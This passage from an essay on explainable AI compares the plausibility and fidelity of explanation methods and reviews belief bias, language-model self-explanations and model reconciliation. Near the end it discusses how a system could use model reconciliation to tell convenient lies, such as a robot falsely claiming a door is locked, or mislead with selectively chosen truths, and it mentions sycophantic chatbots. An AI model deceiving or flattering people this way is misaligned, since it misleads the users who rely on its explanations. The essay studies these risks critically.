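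This fits the idea that plausible explanations persuade people, but the cause could run the other way. A surgeon who had already reached the AI's answer had good reason to say that the map matched her judgement. The analysis still found an effect of plausibility after adjusting for how easy each scan was, but that does not rule out this possibility. Jin and colleagues call agreement a weak indicator because it mixes surgeons who followed the AI with surgeons who would have given the same answer anyway.

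They also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans, using networks that were right about 89% of the time. The methods with the highest average plausibility also produced the most misleading explanations, partly because a method that gives plausible maps more often can also give them more often when the prediction is wrong. If a model is wrong about 10% of scans, a method that gives plausible maps 30% of the time, whether or not the prediction is right, will produce misleading maps for 3% of scans. A method that does so 70% of the time will produce them for 7%. The result is still a good reason to be careful about picking a method by its average score. The methods also differed in fidelity. The only five with similarly high fidelity showed the same tendency, but they were too few for a proper test.

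A good score may not carry over to another model either. When Jin and colleagues moved from brain scans to knee scans, the ranking of twelve of the methods stayed only roughly the same. Their explanations were also less plausible on the knee scans, where the networks were right only about 70% of the time.

### How belief bias can change a ranking

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people do a task, instead of scoring how closely it matches human reasoning. This should be stricter than asking whether people like the explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. In a popular test, people predict the model's answer. But if the model is usually right, they can do well by working out the right answer themselves.

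González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether belief bias affects which explanation method performs best. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logical. They showed 123 people short passages with questions and asked them to pick the words that a model would give as its answer. Some people saw only the text. Others also saw the ten words that most influenced the model's output according to one of two methods, gradients or integrated gradients. Both calculate how the output responds to changes in the input.

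To stop people from relying on their prior beliefs, the researchers added a deliberately poor model, which always answered with the question's last word, at its first occurrence in the passage. They also altered some passages by adding sentences that fool models but not people. After each guess, participants saw the model's actual answer, so they could learn how it tended to respond. The table shows how often they predicted the model's answer correctly, excluding each person's first 15 questions.

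| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, distracting sentences | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Poor model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Poor model, distracting sentences | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Integrated gradients would rank first in the usual test, which uses a good model and ordinary passages, but the ranking reversed with the poor model. The distracting sentences made the good model harder to predict but did not change the ranking, so the reversal came from using a model whose answers people could not predict just by answering the question correctly themselves.

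In a further experiment, 48 people looked at explanations of two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one of the two was the poor model, people chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers replaced the poor model with a mediocre one, accuracy was still 85% with gradients but fell to 52% with integrated gradients, barely better than chance.

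Although this is only one comparison of two methods on one kind of task, it shows that a ranking can depend on how much the model agrees with its users. It does not show that gradients have higher fidelity. In the harder comparison, about half the comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether those words were the more accurate explanation, and whether an engineer would have made better use of them.

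### What plausibility is good for

There are still reasons to measure plausibility. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot make sense of an explanation they find implausible. The example of the bee and the flowers suggests that this claim is too strong, since a caption made an implausible reason clear. Dembinsky and colleagues make a more modest claim, including plausibility among their seven criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Their plausibility criterion also covers expectations about the method itself, such as the expectation that different inputs should get different explanations, which is one of Honegger's axioms.

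A better reason is that a low score can expose a faulty model, if the explanation is accurate. The map over the hospital tag scores 0, and a radiologist needs to know that the model relied on the tag. Jin and colleagues accept this use. They propose judging a method by how well the plausibility of its explanations tracks what the user wants to find out, such as whether the prediction is wrong or whether the model relies on a bias.

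The two ways of scoring can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose the X-ray model relies on the lung in 80 images and on the tag in 20. An accurate method scores 0.75 for plausibility on the 80 and 0 on the 20, averaging 0.60. The method that always highlights the lung scores higher, averaging 0.75. But only the accurate method can help a radiologist identify the 20 images on which to distrust the model.

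Existing methods do not seem very good at revealing when a model is wrong or relies on false clues. Jin and colleagues cite research in which 16 methods for explaining brain scans showed a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and prediction quality. Another of their studies found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical tasks. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations revealed known false clues only some of the time, and in a study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, two of six methods responded strongly to such clues. For now, a doctor who takes a plausible explanation as a sign that the diagnosis is right will often be mistaken.

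### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in its own words, without a separate explanation method. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. Developers train the models to write coherent, helpful text, and the models tend to agree with their users. The position paper also cites studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

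Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, mainly because the model produces an explanation the same way it produces an answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Neither reason is enough to show that a particular explanation is false.

Plausibility is harder to score for free-text explanations than for highlighted words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* points out that free text has no correct explanation to compare with. The score also depends on who gives it. A patient may be impressed by technical terms in a paragraph where a doctor would spot an invented fact. People also have good grounds to disagree about why a post is or isn't hateful, so agreement with one person's reason is a poor standard.

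Fidelity is hard to test too. Researchers often delete the words that an explanation mentions and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model labels a film review negative and gives the word "disappointed" as its reason. If the label stays the same without that word, the explanation may have been false, or the model may have relied on what it learned about the film in training. If the label changes, the word may still not have been the reason, since even removing a comma can change a model's answer. Models can also answer the same question differently on different runs. If the label changes in 10% of repeated runs on the original review and in 12% after the word is deleted, there is almost no evidence that the word mattered. A fair test would therefore compare the deletion with repeated runs on the original review and with harmless edits.

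Another option is to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, often gave people a wrong idea of how the model would behave. The problem that González and colleagues found gets worse as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict nearly all its answers without reading the explanations, so the test has to include enough questions that the model gets wrong.

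Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also measure actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and act on them. They call self-explanations potentially highly actionable despite the doubts about fidelity, but they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These claims can be reconciled if people treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate, as they suggest. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check each point against the patient's records.

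In that role, the explanation needs to be true of the patient, and it matters less whether it describes how the model works. The homeowner can likewise ask his neighbours whether large houses on the street are expensive to heat, regardless of how a chatbot came up with the idea. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also want self-explanations to help people audit and contest automated decisions. A rejected loan applicant who suspects a model counted her age against her cannot find out by judging whether its stated reasons make sense, because a model that did use her age could give the same reasons.

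## Can an explainer use a listener's beliefs without agreeing with them?

An explanation method designed to match the homeowner's belief about size would omit size or show it raising the prediction. An explainer could instead use his belief to work out what he doesn't know. If size lowered the prediction, he is unlikely to guess that, so it is probably the most useful thing to tell him. On this view, an explainer uses a listener's beliefs to help decide what to say and how to say it, but not to decide what is true.

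### Explanation as conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people who cooperate in a conversation follow four maxims. They say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the hearer needs and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation), and speak clearly (manner). The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that explaining something to another person is a form of conversation and should follow the same maxims. According to Miller's survey, Hilton holds that an explainer works out why an event happened and then chooses the part of the answer that fills the gap in the hearer's knowledge.

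The hearer's beliefs matter when a speaker chooses what to say, because they determine what is relevant and how much information is enough. They don't affect whether the speaker meets the maxim of quality, which depends on the speaker's own beliefs and the evidence. A speaker who repeats a hearer's mistake to please him breaks that maxim, even if the conversation goes well.

Miller also describes an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues on whether people explain things this way. Participants read about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school, and about the circumstances of the fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants tended to pick a cause they thought the listener didn't know, so explanations of the same assault varied with the listener without anyone having to say anything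 false. But these listeners only lacked information, whereas the homeowner holds a belief that may be wrong.

### What the listener considers possible

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines an explanation relative to what the listener knows. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of situations the listener considers possible. In outline, a fact explains an event relative to $\mathcal{K}$ if it meets four conditions.

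1. The event happens in every situation in $\mathcal{K}$, so the listener already knows that it happened.
2. In every situation in $\mathcal{K}$ where the fact is true, it is enough to cause the event.
3. No part of the fact would be enough without the rest.
4. The fact is true in some situations in $\mathcal{K}$ and false in others, so the listener neither knows it nor rules it out.

Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer. The second condition can also make an explanation longer. If two arsonists each dropped a match and it took both matches to burn the forest, naming one arsonist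 isn't enough.

The definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. If the listener thinks that either lightning or a match could have started a fire, both count as explanations, even though only one of them may have happened. A mistaken certainty can also exclude a true explanation. A homeowner who is sure that size never puts buyers off rules out every situation in which it does, so "size put buyers off" fails the fourth condition even if it is true. Halpern and Pearl write about what a listener knows, and knowledge, unlike belief, can't be false in this way.

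Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, allow for this by letting the listener give up beliefs. For them, a statement $\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to listener $i$ if

$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta \wedge \neg B_i\bot)$$

This means that once the listener revises their beliefs to include $\alpha$, they believe $\beta$ and don't believe a contradiction. In their example, Mary shares a house with Bob and Tom, and the floor is wet because it rained through a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom saw the rain but was away when the others found the hole. Mary tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole.

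Under this definition, Mary could also "explain" the wet floor by telling Bob that Tom had poured water on it. Shvo and colleagues therefore add truthfulness as a separate criterion, which an explanation meets if the explainer believes it. They also suggest preferring plausible explanations, which could mean those that change the listener's beliefs least. This preference would again favor coherence with prior beliefs. It does little harm if it only decides between explanations that Mary believes, but Shvo and colleagues don't say that truthfulness has to come first.

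### Correcting only what matters

Researchers who design robots and planning software have turned the idea into a procedure called model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from a system that has its own model of a task, $\mathcal{M}^R$, and an estimate of the person's model, $\mathcal{M}^H$. The system finds the cheapest plan $\pi^*$ in its own model and checks whether it is also the cheapest in the person's. If it isn't, the system looks for corrections to the person's model that would make it so:

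$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the person's model after the corrections, $C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}})$ is the cost of the plan in that model, and $C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$ is the cost of the best plan in that model. Every correction has to agree with the system's own model. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections that works.

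Suppose a rescue robot takes a route that costs 9, but its human commander has an old map showing a corridor that would cost only 5. The robot knows four things that the map doesn't show: rubble blocks the corridor, a storeroom has flooded, a wall has a new hole in it, and more rubble lies behind the hole. Without that second heap of rubble, the hole would open a route costing 7. The robot searches for the fewest corrections that make its route the lowest-cost one on the commander's map, and it only needs to add the rubble in the corridor.

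| What the robot states | Cheapest route on the commander's map | Cheapest route if the commander later hears about the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The corridor is blocked | 9 | 7 |
| The corridor is blocked, and so is the space behind the wall | 9 | 9 |
| All four differences | 9 | 9 |

The robot chose the explanation "the corridor is blocked" because the commander believed it was open. The explanation depends on that belief and contradicts it. If the commander had already known about the rubble, the robot would have had nothing to explain.

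The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more, as the last column shows. A commander who later hears about the hole, but not about the rubble behind it, will again think the robot chose badly. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns from the system's model. In this case it needs two corrections and still leaves out the flooded storeroom, which doesn't affect the route.

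The robot could instead do what the commander expects, so that no explanation is needed. It would then have to clear the corridor, which might cost far more than 9. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on simulated rescue missions. On average, the robot's own best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that matched the person's map cost 16 and needed none. The averages cover partly different maps, so the true gap may be larger or smaller.

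The same paper reports tests of whether people find such explanations natural. Twelve participants who had to justify a route to a teammate with an outdated map mostly listed every difference. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest set of corrections. In a separate test, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best possible, and those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. Participants asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map, so a route that matched their expectations didn't always satisfy them.

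The results show that people can follow a correction of this kind. The results are weaker evidence about long-held beliefs, because these participants had no attachment to their maps and the researchers had warned the 27 judges that their maps might be wrong.

### What the listener does with a correction

A small correction can lead a listener to change many beliefs. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, point out that most research on model reconciliation assumes people change their beliefs as little as possible. In their alternative, a person adds the explanation to their existing beliefs and then drops beliefs until none conflict. The remaining beliefs must still explain the surprising fact, but the person may drop more than necessary.

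Suppose the homeowner thinks that his house and his neighbour's are expensive because they are large. He then learns that his own is cheap because it costs so much to heat. He could make an exception for his house and still believe that the neighbour's is expensive. Or he could give up the rule that large houses are expensive, which would leave him with no view on the neighbour's price. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure the change as a share of all the specific facts he believes before or after the explanation. Of these six facts, three change if he makes an exception and four change if he drops the rule.

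Participants in experiments on belief revision usually changed the general rule, so an explainer should expect a listener to make this larger change too. If the rule holds for 950 houses out of 1,000, an owner who abandons it after one true explanation will be wrong more often than before. The explainer can reduce this risk by saying what remains true, for example that size still raises the price of most houses.

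### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people learn more when an explanation addresses a mistake they are likely to make. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of several invented people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who exercises little, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants did five of these tasks alone, then 14 with or without help from a simulated AI, then five more alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time, and people without help were right about 30% of the time.

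To predict people's mistakes, the researchers trained a model on the choices of other laypeople. For Natalie, it predicted resistance training. People given the contrastive explanation first read that many people would choose this. They then read that resistance training may build more muscle, but that pilates was recommended because it does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed only the reasons for pilates. Of two other groups, one saw pilates contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise, and the other saw it contrasted with the exercise they had just picked themselves.

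| Help during the middle tasks | Right answers afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

The scores in the middle column adjust for how well people did at the start. Participants who saw the predicted choice learned more than those who saw one-sided explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), and more than those who had no help, by 0.65. The second comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers removed people who performed near chance only from the groups that had an AI. While they had help, participants who saw the predicted choice got 56% of decisions right, about the same as the 58%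 for those who saw one-sided explanations.

This is good evidence for explaining by contrast, but weaker evidence that the explainer has to know what the listener believes. The predicted choice beat the random one by only 0.26 standard deviations, which was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the random exercises were often sensible enough to be worth comparing. Contrasting the AI's advice with a person's actual choice worked no better than contrasting it with the choice predicted for an average layperson, and it left people feeling less competent and less free to decide, perhaps because the AI seemed to be criticising them.

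The explanations didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. The researchers made the AI err by having it suggest the wrong answer that laypeople were most likely to give, and the explanation then compared that answer with an even worse one. On these tasks, participants with an AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without one. So a contrastive explanation can still reinforce a common misconception if the advice behind it is wrong.

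The study also measured learning about exercise, not about how the AI worked, and tested it immediately after the tasks. People who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to opposing views learned more from the predicted contrasts, getting 52% right afterwards compared with 42% for low scorers. The approach may therefore help less with listeners who are firmly attached to a belief.

### When the listener has no relevant belief

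*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of model reconciliation in which both sides' beliefs are lists of logical statements. The explanation adds statements from the system's list to the person's and removes any of the person's statements that conflict. If the person's list is empty, there are no mistaken beliefs to remove, and the system must supply everything needed to derive the conclusion, just as it would in an explanation that ignores the listener.

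Schut and colleagues studied a similar case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers extracted concepts from its internal workings and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new positions. All four improved, but with so few players, practice or luck could explain some of the improvement.

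Even here, the researchers used what people already knew to decide what was not worth teaching. The concepts came from AlphaZero, and the researchers kept only those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

### What if the explainer is wrong about the listener?

All these methods except the last depend on an estimate of what the listener believes. Shvo and colleagues define when such an estimate is good enough. The beliefs of explainer $i$ are "adequate" for listener $j$ and fact $\beta$ if, for every statement $\alpha$,

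$$B_i\,Expl(j,\alpha,\beta) \;\text{ if and only if }\; Expl(j,\alpha,\beta)$$

Here $Expl(j,\alpha,\beta)$ means that $\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to $j$. The explainer must therefore be right about which statements would explain $\beta$ to the listener and which wouldn't. The paper's adequacy theorem states that if the explainer also knows which explanations the listener prefers, the explanation the explainer considers best for the listener is in fact the best for them.

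The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guarantee. "Best" also means best by the listener's own preferences. If the homeowner prefers flattering explanations, an explainer with adequate beliefs will identify the most flattering one as best, and only a separate requirement that explanations be truthful can rule it out.

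Mary can misjudge what Bob knows in several ways. If she forgets that he was with her when they found the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which is more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and he still doesn't know why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she says nothing. She may be unhelpful in each case, but she says nothing false.

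Estimating a listener's beliefs also takes work. An explainer can ask people what they think first, but Buçinca's participants disliked having their own choices corrected. It can also study past decisions or assume that a professional follows the published guidelines, though either could be wrong about a particular person. Or it can wait for a question. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, a 2021 paper on planning software, the user asks why the plan doesn't do something else, and the system adds that alternative to the problem as a constraint. When a commander asks "Why not the corridor?", the robot learns the relevant belief without having to guess it.

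When the explainer is still unsure what the listener believes, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues assign probabilities to the listener's possible beliefs. Their method searches for statements that make the conclusion more probable to the listener and are less likely to conflict with those beliefs. This is sensible when several true explanations would do equally well, but it also biases the system against the correction that a mistaken listener most needs.

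### Using the same estimate to persuade

An explainer who knows what someone believes also knows what would persuade them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, acknowledge that a system can use model reconciliation to generate lies. They suggest that some of these lies might help a team work better, but warn that the ethics need careful thought.

The procedure requires every correction to agree with the system's own model, and this rule separates explaining from lying. Suppose rubble blocks two corridors that both lead to the same side door. The robot needs two corrections to justify its longer route to another entrance. Without the rule, it could justify the route with a single false statement, that the side door is locked. A designer who rewarded short explanations that people accept would therefore favor the false statement over the two corrections.

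The rule doesn't stop an explainer from misleading someone by choosing which true statements to make. Shvo and colleagues show that an explainer can choose a statement that one listener will understand and another won't, as when one parent tells the other something in front of a child. A lender could likewise tell an applicant only about the factors she already expects to count. A sycophantic chatbot also adapts to its user's opinion, but it changes its answer as well as its wording.

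### Does this answer Honegger?

An explainer can respect Honegger's demand to keep prior beliefs out of the explanation method by separating two tasks. First, an ordinary method such as SHAP computes what each feature contributed, without any information about the listener. The explainer then compares these contributions with what the listener expects and decides what to mention. Suppose the result for the homeowner is as follows.

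| Feature | Contribution to the prediction | What the owner expects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −30k | +20k | −50k |
| Location | −25k | −25k | 0 |
| Garden | +5k | 0 | +5k |

An explainer who wanted to agree with him would mention location, while one who followed Grice would mention size, because that is where he is most wrong about the model. The second approach is close to the version of Jeyasothy's recipe that favours features the user doesn't know, but it considers what he believes about each feature, not just which features he knows. The numbers in the "contribution" column stay the same whatever he believes.

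Keeping these tasks apart answers the part of Honegger's objection about false explanations. If the estimate of the owner's beliefs is wrong, he may hear something he already knew and miss something he didn't, but what he hears is still as accurate as the method that produced it. In BayLIME, by contrast, a mistaken prior can change the reported effect of size from negative to positive. The separation also makes the choice of what to report easier to check, since anyone with the full list of contributions can see what the explainer left out.

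The listener's beliefs now affect the presentation, though, where a bad choice, such as mentioning only the location, can still mislead. The whole system is also less general than SHAP alone. Buçinca and colleagues had to collect laypeople's choices about exercise before they could predict a mistake, and those data would be useless for explaining house prices.

Model reconciliation is also difficult to apply to a machine-learning model because, as Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues note, it assumes that the system's model is correct and the person's needs correcting. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that has just seen the rubble, but it would have been dangerous for the pneumonia model, because the doctors were right about asthma. The explainer should therefore present the difference as a fact about the model: "You may expect asthma to raise the predicted risk, but in this model it lowers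 it." A doctor can accept that sentence without changing any belief about asthma, and then knows exactly where to look for a fault. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to respond by proposing a change to the system's model instead.
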